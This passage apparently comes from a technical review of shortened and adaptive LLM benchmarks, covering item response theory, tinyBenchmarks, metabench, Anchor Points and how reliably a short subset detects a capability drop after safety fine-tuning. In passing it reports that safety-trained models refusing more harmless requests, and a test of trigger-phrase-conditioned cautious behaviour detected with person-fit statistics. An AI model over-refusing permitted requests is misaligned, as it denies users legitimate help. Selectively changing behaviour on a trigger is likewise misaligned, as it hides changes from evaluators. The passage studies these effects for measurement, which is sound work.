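In an adaptive test, the model's answers so far determine which item comes next. The software starts from a neutral estimate of ability and picks the item with the most information at that level. After each answer it updates the estimate and picks again, until it reaches a set number of items or a small enough standard error.

Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks using 102 source models, then tested the method on six other models during pretraining, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. To separate the effects of IRT scoring and item selection, they also scored random subsets of items, first by ordinary accuracy and then by IRT. The table compares the three approaches, and lower figures are better.

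| Method | Noise, 100 items | Noise, 500 items | Rank error, 100 items | Rank error, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 19.8 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 17.8 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 6.1 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Noise here is the total size of the score changes between consecutive saved versions of a model, divided by the net change over the run. Rank error is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, and adaptive selection accounts for nearly all of the reduction in noise.

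Comparing successive versions of one model is similar to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, so the lower noise is encouraging for capability checks. But Hofmann and colleagues followed models that were mostly improving, and they excluded post-trained models from both the calibration and the tests. Their results therefore do not show how well the method would detect a loss caused by safety training.

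A team that uses adaptive testing has to compare estimated abilities, because percentages of right answers can mislead. A weaker model receives easier items, so the base and fine-tuned models might each get about half of their items right. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that the pass rate on items chosen for their information need not match the pass rate on the whole benchmark. The two models may also receive different items, which loses the advantage of pairing. A team could keep that advantage by choosing items that suit the base model and running both models on the same list.

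Very short adaptive tests are still imprecise. Li and colleagues estimated ability on HellaSwag with an average error of 0.157 using 41 items on average, compared with 0.240 using 100 random items. An error of 0.157 is about half the 0.3 loss in the worked example. Comparing two models involves two such errors, although any part common to both would cancel out.

Adaptive selection also loses its advantage as tests get longer, at least for estimating a benchmark's full score. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptive items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random subsets did at least as well as adaptive ones on five of the eight. A team that can run several hundred items to estimate a benchmark's full score may therefore gain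 little from adaptive testing.

### Using answer probabilities

A right-or-wrong score doesn't measure how much probability the model gave the correct answer. If fine-tuning lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, a model that picks its most likely answer still gets the item right. On multiple-choice items, researchers can sometimes obtain these probabilities and use them as scores, which could reveal a decline before any answer changes.

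In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fit one two-parameter model to both kinds of data. Their approach, fractional-response IRT, treats p as the expected score, so an observation can be 0, 1 or any fraction in between. In their simulations, probabilities gave more precise estimates of both ability and item properties. When they began with 100 source models that had right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The size of this gain depends on how much the probabilities vary, which they chose for the simulation rather than measured.

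Madaan and colleagues divided the average score of ten real models by its standard deviation across seeds. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, this ratio was about eight times as high for probabilities as for accuracy, and on HellaSwag it was about three times as high. These figures overstate the advantage of probabilities because the average includes the 25% that guessing would earn. With that 25% subtracted, the ratio for probabilities is only about 1.5 times as high as for accuracy on ARC-Challenge, and it is lower than for accuracy on HellaSwag.

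Some companies do not provide probabilities, and they are not directly available for models that reason at length before answering. When Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that had both probabilities and right-or-wrong scores for MMLU, the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates, so a team has to score the base and fine-tuned models in the same way. Fine-tuning can also make a model less confident without reducing its ability, so a lower probability does not always indicate a loss.

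### One ability or several

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability explains performance on every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this assumption fits safety benchmarks poorly. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety ability would combine an improvement with a fault.

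Capability benchmarks can have the same problem. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate model to each MMLU subject. A single component accounted for 64% of the variation in answers in high school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. A single ability score may therefore be a poor measure of mathematics, which matters because safety training can weaken reasoning. But adding dimensions does not always help. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with multidimensional models than with one ability per benchmark.

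A loss confined to one kind of item may hardly change the overall ability estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible on a benchmark of harmful requests. The models' estimated ability to refuse rose by a median of 1.69 units when the instruction applied to every item. The estimate rose by 0.24 to 0.35 when the instruction applied only to their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

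A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged at least 80% of these narrower, selective changes but only 35% of the uniform ones. A capability check could use both measures, although this experiment changed the models' behaviour with prompts, not fine-tuning.

IRT also assumes local independence, meaning that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one item does not help predict its answer to another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found evidence against this in data from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. When items violate this assumption, adding up their information overstates the test's precision.

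### Too few source models

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, whereas a language-model benchmark may have many more items than models. Running the same models repeatedly does not add test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

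The problem is worst for the items that look most useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured those items' discrimination again in the other. With a standard fit, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Because information depends on discrimination squared, items that keep 28% would provide about 8% of the expected information at the same p. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised the figures for discrimination to 68% and 76%.

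Item values also become outdated. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on nearly 3,000 models released before May 2024. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no source model can answer. It therefore cannot distinguish among those items when testing a stronger model.

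### Faulty items

On a mislabelled item, the answer key marks a wrong answer as right. Strong models fail the item because they give the correct answer, and a model that gets weaker may begin to pass it. A capability check would then count the model's decline on that item as a gain, which would partly hide the overall loss.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, search for such items using a four-parameter model. The fourth parameter is the highest success rate that even an extremely able model would reach. They fit each item once with this ceiling at 100% and once with it at zero, and flag the item if the zero ceiling fits better. Using results from 114 models, they flagged 874 of almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. For most items,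 an AI model made that judgement based on several other models' assessments, so these percentages depend partly on its accuracy.

Hu and colleagues flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. Across three groups of six models, they flagged 48% to 58% of the items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 4% to 8% in MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 4% to 28% depending on the models. A flagged item is worth inspecting, but its answer key may still be correct.

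Adaptive testing avoids many faulty items because such items tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in sets of 100 chosen at random from MMLU, and 0.01 in sets of 100 chosen adaptively.

### Do IRT subsets add noise?

Madaan and colleagues object that subsets chosen with IRT are too noisy for comparing models. They tested their ten models on 100 items per benchmark from tinyBenchmarks, a collection of subsets chosen with the help of IRT. The standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.21 points on the full HellaSwag benchmark to 2.1 on the subset, and to 2.4 when they used the IRT-based estimate of the full score. On ARC-Challenge it rose from 0.8 to between 1.8 and 1.9. A three-point difference between two of these models on HellaSwag would be about ten times the typical noise on the full benchmark, but about equal to the noise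 on the subset.

They also compared how the full benchmarks and the subsets ranked 70 models. In the worst case, the two rankings disagreed on the order of 12% of model pairs, and these reversals were more common among the better models. In a separate test, they held out the 14 best models and found that items that discriminated well among the rest often did not discriminate well among these 14.

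Some extra noise is inevitable with 100 items, however researchers choose them, and Madaan and colleagues did not compare the IRT subsets with random ones of the same size. Hofmann and colleagues did, and their results partly support the objection. Noise between saved versions was 30.5 with tinyBenchmarks and 19.8 with 100 random items. It fell to 6.1 when they chose 100 items adaptively, so they attribute the problem to using fixed items, not to IRT itself.

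This answers the objection for noise within a single training run. Hofmann and colleagues did not repeat the comparison across seeds, and they agree that calibrations need regular updating as models improve. For a capability check, the items must also relate to ability in the same way before and after fine-tuning, and neither study tested this.

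## How benchmarks are shortened and what differences survive

Test designers have shortened tests for humans for more than a century to save time. Test theory explains how a short test can rank people well and still be nearly useless for measuring how much each person has changed. A capability check after fine-tuning measures how much a model has changed, so the same problem arises when researchers shorten a benchmark.

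### Reliability and test length

Classical test theory treats a score as the sum of a true score and random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. It runs from 0, when the variation is all error, to 1, when there is no error.

Making a test k times as long with comparable questions leaves the true scores alone and cuts the error variance of the average score to 1/k of what it was. If the original reliability is r, then

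new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. It also applies to shortened tests, where k is below 1. Suppose a test's scores have a total variance of 1, with 0.95 from true scores and 0.05 from error, so its reliability is 0.95. Cutting the test to a tenth of its length raises the error variance tenfold, to 0.5. Reliability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 0.66.

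Reliability also depends on how much the tested models' true scores vary. If the standard deviation is 4 points for the error and 15 for the true scores, reliability is 0.93. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same test has a reliability of 0.20. A subset can therefore be very reliable for comparing models on a public leaderboard but unreliable for comparing several fine-tuned versions of one model.

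### Why differences are less reliable than scores

Suppose researchers test many models before and after fine-tuning and want to know which ones lost the most. If the two sets of scores have the same variance, the same reliability r, a correlation of c and independent errors, then

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Models that were strong before fine-tuning are usually still strong afterwards, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the true variation between models but keeps the errors of both scores. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.95, and their correlation is 0.90. The true differences and the combined errors then each have a variance of 0.10, so the difference score has a reliability of only 0.50.

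Cutting the test to a tenth of its length raises the error variance of the difference from 0.10 to 1.0, which lowers the reliability of the difference to 0.10/1.10, or 0.09. The correlation between the two short scores falls to 0.62, and the formula again gives 0.09. About 91% of the variation in the measured drops would then be noise, so a ranking of safety methods by those drops would mostly reflect chance.

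A test with low reliability can still detect a loss. If fine-tuning lowered every model's score by exactly five points, the true drops would not vary and their reliability would be zero, yet a long enough test would measure the drop precisely. Reliability describes how well a test shows which models lost more, whereas power is the probability that it detects a loss in a given model. The formula assumes independent errors. When both models answer the same items, part of the error is shared and cancels, so the two reliabilities would be higher than 0.50 and 0.09, but the error variance would still grow tenfold.

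### Known faults of short forms

Psychologists call a shortened test a short form. A short form isn't necessarily as reliable or valid as the full test, though people often assume it is. Test developers tend to keep the items that correlate most strongly with the total score, which can narrow the content. If they choose the items and evaluate the short form on the same group of people, they will overstate its quality, because some items looked good in that group by chance.

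Another mistake is to correlate the short form with a long form that contains it. The same answers, with the same errors, then count toward both scores and inflate the correlation. In the example above, the tenth-length test would correlate at 0.83 with the full test that includes it and at 0.79 with a fresh full test. The inflation would be much larger for the difference scores, from 0.21 without the overlap to 0.43 with it.

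The overlap is harmless if the aim is only to reproduce the score on a fixed benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. It is misleading when researchers generalize the result to similar questions.

### Random and stratified subsets

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to draw items at random. When a random subset of n items is used to estimate the score on a fixed benchmark of N items, the usual standard error should be multiplied by √(1 − n/N). This correction makes no practical difference for 100 items out of 14,000, but it reduces the standard error by 29% when the subset is half of the benchmark.

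Stratified sampling divides the benchmark into groups, often by subject, and draws a set number of items from each. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a stratified sample of 100 items takes two from each of 43 subjects and one from each of the other 14. Researchers can also group items by difficulty, estimated from source models' answers.

Stratification removes the error that arises when a sample happens to have too many easy or hard items. Suppose half the items in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and the base model gets 95% of the easy items right and 45% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and drawing equal numbers from each half cuts the variance of its estimated score by 30%.

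Stratification helps far less in estimating the drop. Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy by one point on the easy half and five on the hard half, so that overall accuracy falls to 67%, as in the earlier example with a changed-item rate of 10%. Stratification then reduces the variance of the estimated drop by only 0.4%, because pairing has already cancelled most of the error from an unusually easy or hard sample. More elaborate methods also get much of their advantage from correcting for difficulty.

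### Anchor Points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, started from the observation that many items in a benchmark are redundant. If models that are confident in the right answer to one item are also confident on another, running both adds little. Their method works as follows:

1. Run at least ten source models on the whole benchmark and record the probability that each gives to the correct answer of each item.
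2. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and calculate, for every pair of items, how strongly they correlate across the source models.
3. Choose a set number of items, the anchor points, so that every other item correlates as strongly as possible with its nearest anchor. This is a standard clustering problem called k-medoids.
4. Run a new model on the anchors only, and average the probabilities it gives to the correct answers, weighting each anchor by the number of items it represents.

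The test used six language-classification datasets and 87 combinations of model and prompt. In each of 100 runs, ten randomly chosen combinations served as sources and the other 77 were ranked. Averaged over sets of 1 to 30 items, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items, which corresponds to about 81% and 76% of pairs in the right order.

A second version of the method predicts the new model's answer to every item the model was not run on. With ten anchors, the predictions matched the model's actual choices on 80% of items on average, and with 100 anchors on 81%. The predictions can show roughly where a model is weak, but they are wrong on about 20% of items. If fine-tuning changes the result on only 10% of items, they are too inaccurate to identify which items the model no longer gets right.

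Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that ranking accuracy levels off near 100 items and that, on larger sets, anchor points can do worse than randomly chosen items. Some items in sparse regions of the benchmark stayed poorly represented however many anchors they used. They say they want to provide a signal that takes little compute during development, not to replace large benchmarks.

### tinyBenchmarks

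In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) adapted the clustering idea to larger benchmarks and added item response theory (IRT). For MMLU, they used the right-or-wrong answers of 395 models from a public leaderboard, taking three-quarters of the models as source models and the rest for testing. They fitted a multidimensional IRT model that described each item by its difficulty and the abilities it requires. They then grouped items with similar descriptions into 100 clusters and kept the item closest to the centre of each. As with anchor points, each kept item is weighted by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

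The weighted average of the answers is one estimate of the full score. A second estimate, p-IRT, uses the answers to work out the new model's abilities, then predicts its chance of success on every item it has not run:

p-IRT = (right answers on the n items run + predicted chances on the other N − n) / N

When only 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items are run, more than 99% of the terms in this sum are predictions. The 100 answers affect the sum mainly by determining the estimated abilities. If the IRT model incorrectly describes how abilities translate into answers, the predictions are biased, and running more items reduces this bias only slowly.

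A third estimate, gp-IRT, combines the other two:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted average of the answers) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

The weight λ is b² / (σ²/n + b²), where b is the typical bias of the IRT predictions and σ² is the variance of answers across items. Suppose b is 2 points and σ² is 0.2. With 100 random items, λ is 0.17, so the estimate relies mostly on the IRT model. With 1,000, λ is 0.67, because the observed average is now more reliable than the IRT model. For clustered items, the researchers divide σ² by four, assuming they are less noisy than random ones. This raises λ at 100 items to 0.44.

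With 100 items, the best version estimated MMLU accuracy with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and it would take about 330 random items to reduce that to 2. The error stayed within 4 points for all but one of the 99 test models, a very weak one. The methods also worked well when the test models were newer than the source models, and the IRT-based subset was only slightly less accurate on models specialised in fields such as code or biology.

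Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. They also suggest that the savings will let developers evaluate models more often during fine-tuning.

### metabench

For *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) had far more source models. They used results from more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks from a combined 28,632 items to 858. They first removed items that nearly every model got right, items whose scores barely varied between models, and items unrelated to the overall score. Next they drew 10,000 random subsets from each benchmark and kept a set of 350 items that predicted the full score well. Finally, they fitted IRT models with one ability per benchmark and selected items that together provide information across the whole range of abilities.

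A regression curve fitted to the source models converted each model's results into a full-benchmark score. On held-out models, the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, averaged 1.24 points per benchmark and was 0.58 points for the average score across all six benchmarks.

They criticise tinyBenchmarks for fitting models with up to 15 abilities to data from only 395 language models, and for choosing items by clustering, which can leave parts of the ability range poorly covered. On MMLU, they report an average error of 0.97 points, about half that of tinyBenchmarks.

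Their results also show that random items can work well with the same kind of regression. With subsets of 200 items or fewer, the median error was below 3 points on every benchmark. At 350 items, their IRT estimates had errors of 0.85 to 1.42 points, compared with 1.05 to 1.68 for the best random subsets. The regression helps by learning whether a subset is easier or harder than the whole benchmark and correcting for it.

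The first filtering step could weaken a capability check, because a model damaged by fine-tuning might fail items that nearly every source model gets right. Kipnis and colleagues also provide a second version of metabench that shares no items with the first, for people who test a model repeatedly. A check should use the same version before and after fine-tuning, because switching versions would lose the benefit of pairing.

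### Why one model's error does not give the error of a drop

The tinyBenchmarks error of about 2 points applies to one model's score, and a before-and-after comparison uses two scores, each with its own error. The errors cancel if the subset overestimates both models by 2 points, but if it overestimates the base model by 2 points and underestimates the fine-tuned model by 2, a true drop of zero looks like a drop of 4.

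The result therefore depends on how closely the two errors are related. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average absolute error of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5. The table shows how this would affect the drop.

| Correlation between the two errors | Average error of the drop | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |
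| 0 | 2.8 points | 9.9 points |
| −0.5 | 3.5 points | 12.2 points |

A fine-tuned model resembles its base model, so their errors are likely to be positively correlated. In the 70-to-67 example, the correlation is 0.77 with random items. It falls to 0.67 in the stratified version, because correcting for difficulty mainly removes error that the two models share. Halving each model's error may therefore reduce the error in the estimated drop by less than half, or barely at all.

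*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that, with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated individual models' scores less accurately than random sampling but was better at putting pairs of models in the right order.

### Which differences survive

Yauney and colleagues asked how often a subset of a benchmark ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with results from 366 to 447 models per benchmark. They compared four methods of choosing the subset with two random baselines. The methods were Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, picking items that are as varied as possible, and sampling stratified by the source models' confidence. One baseline was simple random sampling, and the other randomly sampled equal numbers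 of items from each subject.

Each trial split the benchmark in half and selected a subset of items from one half, using 300 source models if the selection method needed them. The subset was then tested on 50 other models. This was repeated 50 times with new random splits of items and models, for subsets of 10 to 1,000 items.

They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full set of items, in steps of half a point. For each step, they calculated the share of pairs that the subset ranked in the same order as the full set. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which this share reaches 80%, so a lower MDAD is better. For accuracy scores, it is measured in percentage points.

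| Items | MDAD |
|---|---|
| 10 | On MMLU, 3 points with the best method, 12.5 with tinyBenchmarks and 20 with random items |
| 25 | On MMLU-Pro, 5 points or more with every method, for similar models of 8 billion parameters |
| 100 | On MMLU-Pro, 3.6 points with Anchor Points, 3.8 with tinyBenchmarks and 4.4 with random items |
| 250 | On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, 2 points or less |
| 1,000 | On BBH, 1 point with tinyBenchmarks; on MMLU-Pro, 2 points with most methods for the similar 8-billion-parameter models |

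With ten items, even the best method needed a gap of 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 6 on BBH to reliably tell which of two models was better. When two models differed by two points on MMLU-Pro, no ten-item method picked the better one more than 65% of the time (chance is 50%). With 500 items, several methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90% of the time.

The 8-billion-parameter models are the closest case to a capability check. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models of this size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. About 51% of the pairs were within five points of each other, and no method could rank those pairs consistently with 25 items. Even with 1,000 items, no method could consistently rank the 21% of pairs within two points of each other. A base model and its fine-tuned version will often score at least this close together, but they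 also tend to agree on more items, which makes a given gap easier to detect.

The MDAD is a lenient standard because it requires only that the better model score higher on the subset, not that the difference be significant. Under the normal approximation, a true difference of 0.84 standard errors puts the models in the right order 80% of the time. Detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors, about 3.3 times the MDAD. In the 70-to-67 example, the fine-tuned model scores lower on 100 random items about 79% of the time, so the MDAD is roughly three points, while the smallest detectable drop is 8.8 points.

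### When random sampling catches up

On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, random sampling became competitive with the other methods at about 250 items. On GPQA it did so at 200, but GPQA has only 448 items. A subset of 200 is nearly all of one half (224 items), so every method was bound to do well.

Anchor Points had the best MDAD with ten items and the worst with 1,000. When Yauney and colleagues used it to choose 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single item, while the largest 10% contained half of the benchmark. Each chosen item is weighted by the size of its cluster, so about 100 items have half of the weight in the score. If every item is equally noisy, the weighted score can be no more precise than an unweighted score from about 360 items. The clusters in tinyBenchmarks were much more even in size.

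Adding source models lowered the MDAD only a little, and for every method, running slightly more items lowered it more. BenTo, which selects whole subjects, chose 801 items from three MMLU subjects and had an MDAD of 1.5 points, the same as 801 random items. The rankings also held up on the held-out half of the benchmark. The MDAD rose by at most half a point on the large benchmarks when the researchers chose items from a whole benchmark, and by up to 1.2 points when they chose items for each subject separately.

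The survey by Ling and colleagues reaches similar conclusions from the wider literature. It finds that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that a subset can preserve an overall ranking while distorting the gaps between models or reversing close pairs. It also finds that methods based on earlier models' answers can lose their advantage when new models are much more capable, and that random sampling then remains competitive.

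Ling and colleagues also describe methods that predict a model's result on every item, run the model on a random subset, and correct the prediction by the average error on that subset. A paired capability check can work the same way if the team has run the base model on the whole benchmark. The base model's results are the predictions for the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model's drop in score on the random subset is the correction. Subtracting that drop from the base model's full score estimates the fine-tuned model's full score. The base model is likely to predict the fine-tuned model's results better than hundreds of unrelated source models would, and the method requires no clustering or IRT.

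### Why rank correlation is a weak test

Papers on shortened benchmarks often report how well the subset reproduces a ranking of many models. The results can look impressive because most pairs of models on a leaderboard have scores that are far apart. With ten anchor points, Yauney and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 on BBH and 0.43 on GPQA, but the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) was about 6 points on both.

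*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI, 2026), a study of models that work with both images and text, makes the same criticism. Its 27 models ranged from about 1 to 10 billion parameters and fell into distinct tiers, so even small random subsets reproduced the ranking. The researchers instead built a short benchmark, DatBench, from the items on which success correlates most strongly with a model's overall performance. They measured a subset's discriminative power by adding up these correlations. The best 40% of items had about 90% of the full benchmark's discriminative power, more than twice as much as the same number of random items.

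That advantage is partly built into the measure, because choosing the items with the highest correlations always gives the highest sum. It does not show how small a drop DatBench can detect in one model. The method also discards items that every model fails, so DatBench reserves up to 20% of each subset for valid items of this kind, which lets stronger models score higher. DatBench has the same drawback as metabench with items that every model passes.

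### The case for small subsets

Researchers who develop short benchmarks mostly defend them for coarse comparisons, and the evidence supports that use. With ten well-chosen items, Yauney and colleagues could usually rank models more than four points apart on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that ten items from Anchor Points or tinyBenchmarks can be enough to give a general sense of a model's performance. With 100 items, they estimated that every method could rank models more than five points apart, even on new questions from the same benchmark. The gap was smaller than that in only 6.9% of comparisons between a model of about 7 billion parameters and one of about 70 billion, but in about a third of comparisons between models of similar size.

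Small subsets are also fairly good at identifying the best model in a large group, because the best model is usually well ahead of most others. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, two-thirds of the top model's comparisons had gaps of more than five points, compared with one-third for a model in the middle. DatBench recommends its short version for use during training and its full version for final reporting.

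A shortened benchmark can similarly find models that fine-tuning has badly damaged. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 40% because 33% of all items change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right. By the formula for paired answers, about 25 random items would detect this drop with 80% power. A team could use such a check to screen its training runs with little compute, then use many more items to test the models that pass.

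## Whether a shortened benchmark stays valid for a fine-tuned model

A random subset of a benchmark gives a fair estimate for any model, because every item has the same chance of being included. A subset chosen using source models' answers is reliable only if the new model gets items right and wrong in roughly the same pattern as those models. Safety fine-tuning can change that pattern, for example by making a model refuse questions about poisons while it still answers other chemistry questions as well as before.

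### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering any given item correctly, whatever training they have had. In the two-parameter model, this requires each item to keep the same difficulty and discrimination before and after fine-tuning. Researchers test for invariance by estimating these values separately in each group and checking whether they differ by more than chance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) describes invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

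A loss of ability does not by itself break invariance. A model that has become slightly worse at everything will mostly start failing items near the limit of its ability while still passing the easy ones, much as a weaker source model would, so a shortened benchmark can measure that kind of loss.

A shortened benchmark can become invalid for a fine-tuned model if the model starts refusing questions. For example, a base model answers an item correctly 82% of the time if the item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty one unit below the model's ability. If refusal training leaves the model's knowledge unchanged but makes it decline this question half the time, its success rate falls to 41%. Under the original item values, a model of the same ability would have that success rate on an item about 1.2 units harder. Anyone who still uses the old difficulty will mistake refusals for a loss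 of ability, and may then expect the model to fail algebra questions too.

### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. A group can do worse on a whole benchmark without DIF if its lower ability explains its score on each item. After refusal training, DIF would most likely appear on items whose wording resembles a harmful request.

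Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested for differential item functioning (DIF) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items. Using the Mantel-Haenszel method, they sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability to refuse, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 sets of answers with no DIF.

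The test for differential item functioning (DIF) flagged 13 items when Stewart and colleagues matched models on a single overall ability. It flagged only one when they matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from treating several abilities as one. But they warn that the narrower ability estimates use the same items as the test and can absorb real differences between developers. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they are not independent test-takers.

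The paper's other comparison shows that a gap in scores can occur without differential item functioning (DIF). Closed models averaged 0.78 on HarmBench and open-weight models averaged 0.51, but the DIF test flagged no items.

DIF can also be widespread. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared items in other languages with their English versions. On average, 48% of items showed significant DIF on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and 32% did on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the shifts in difficulty were large enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average. Changing the language probably alters an item more than fine-tuning alters a model, but the result shows that item values do not always carry over to new conditions.

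None of these comparisons is between base models and their safety-tuned versions. Such a test would need many models of each kind, but a team checking a single fine-tuned model has only one of each.

### Person fit

Person fit is how well a test-taker's answers match the pattern that its ability predicts, and it can be measured for a single model. A common statistic sums the log probabilities that the IRT model assigns to the test-taker's answers, subtracts the expected sum, and divides by the standard deviation. A wrong answer on an item with a 95% chance of success contributes −3.0 to the sum, compared with an expected −0.2, so a few failures on very easy items can make the whole pattern look unlikely.

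Good person fit does not show that a model kept its capabilities, because a model that had become uniformly weaker could still fit well. Fit would be poor for a model that refuses easy toxicology questions but still solves hard physics problems. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' experiment with cautious prompts, person fit likewise detected selective changes much better than uniform ones.

Weak models can also fit badly for other reasons. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) calculated person fit for language models on medical benchmarks. Weak models produced anomalous response patterns much more often than strong ones, which mostly fell within the normal range. In many of the anomalous cases, the model correctly answered at least three items that fewer than 20% of models got right. Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so a fine-tuned model might fit worse than its base simply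 because it guesses more often. A poor fit is therefore a reason to check which items the model failed.

### Losses among items that are not run

tinyBenchmarks uses 100 representative items to estimate accuracy on about 14,000 MMLU items, so each one represents about 140 on average. If a fine-tuned model newly fails 70 of the 140 items in a cluster but still answers the representative correctly, its accuracy on the full benchmark falls by half a percentage point, but the weighted average doesn't change. If the representative is one of the 70, the weighted average falls by a full point.

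These errors cancel out on average if the losses are scattered at random within clusters, but they may not if the losses depend on something the clusters do not reflect. Each cluster groups items that made similar demands on the source models, so it can mix several subjects. Refusal training might affect only the items in a cluster that mention dangerous chemicals.

Suppose a model starts refusing 560 such items that it used to answer correctly, which are 4% of the benchmark and spread over many clusters. A random subset of 100 items would contain four of them on average. If the fixed set of representatives contains only one, with a typical weight, the measured drop will be one point instead of four. A new random subset would probably give a different result, so repeating the check with new subsets would average out an unlucky draw. Rerunning the same representatives would reproduce the error,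 both for this model and for any other that refuses the same items.

Choosing the item nearest the centre of each cluster may add to the problem, because these items tend to be typical. The shortened benchmark could then largely miss a loss concentrated on unusual items.

### How predicted answers can hide a loss

When p-IRT estimates an MMLU score from 100 items, more than 99% of the estimate comes from predictions based on the model's estimated ability. The ability estimate weights each answer by the item's discrimination, so failures on items that barely separated the source models have little effect on it.

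The effect can be large. In the example of the 560 refused items, suppose the subset is a random 100 items that includes exactly four of the refused ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the IRT model has one ability and that the base model had a 70% chance on every item. If the refused items have a discrimination of 0.5 and all the others 1.5, the four failures lower the predicted accuracy by about 1.3 points, although the true drop is 4. If the refused items have a discrimination of 3, the predicted accuracy falls by about 7 points. The shortened benchmark can therefore understate or overstate the drop, depending on how well the affected items separated earlier models.

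The combined estimate, gp-IRT, is less affected because it gives some weight to the observed average. If the observed average fell by the full four points, gp-IRT would drop by about 2.5 points in the first case, using the weight of 0.44 from the earlier example. Using several abilities could also help if some source models were already weak on the same items. But an IRT model is unlikely to have a dimension for a pattern that none of its source models showed.

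### The test on specialised models

Polo and colleagues tested their method on 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance, estimating their MMLU scores from small subsets of the benchmark. They expected these models to do well in some subjects and relatively badly in others, and so to give answers that didn't match the patterns in the source data.

Choosing representative items by clustering the source models' right and wrong answers directly made the estimates clearly worse for the specialised models, while clustering items by their IRT values raised the error only slightly. This may be because IRT describes each item with at most 16 numbers, which leaves out some coincidental patterns among the source models.

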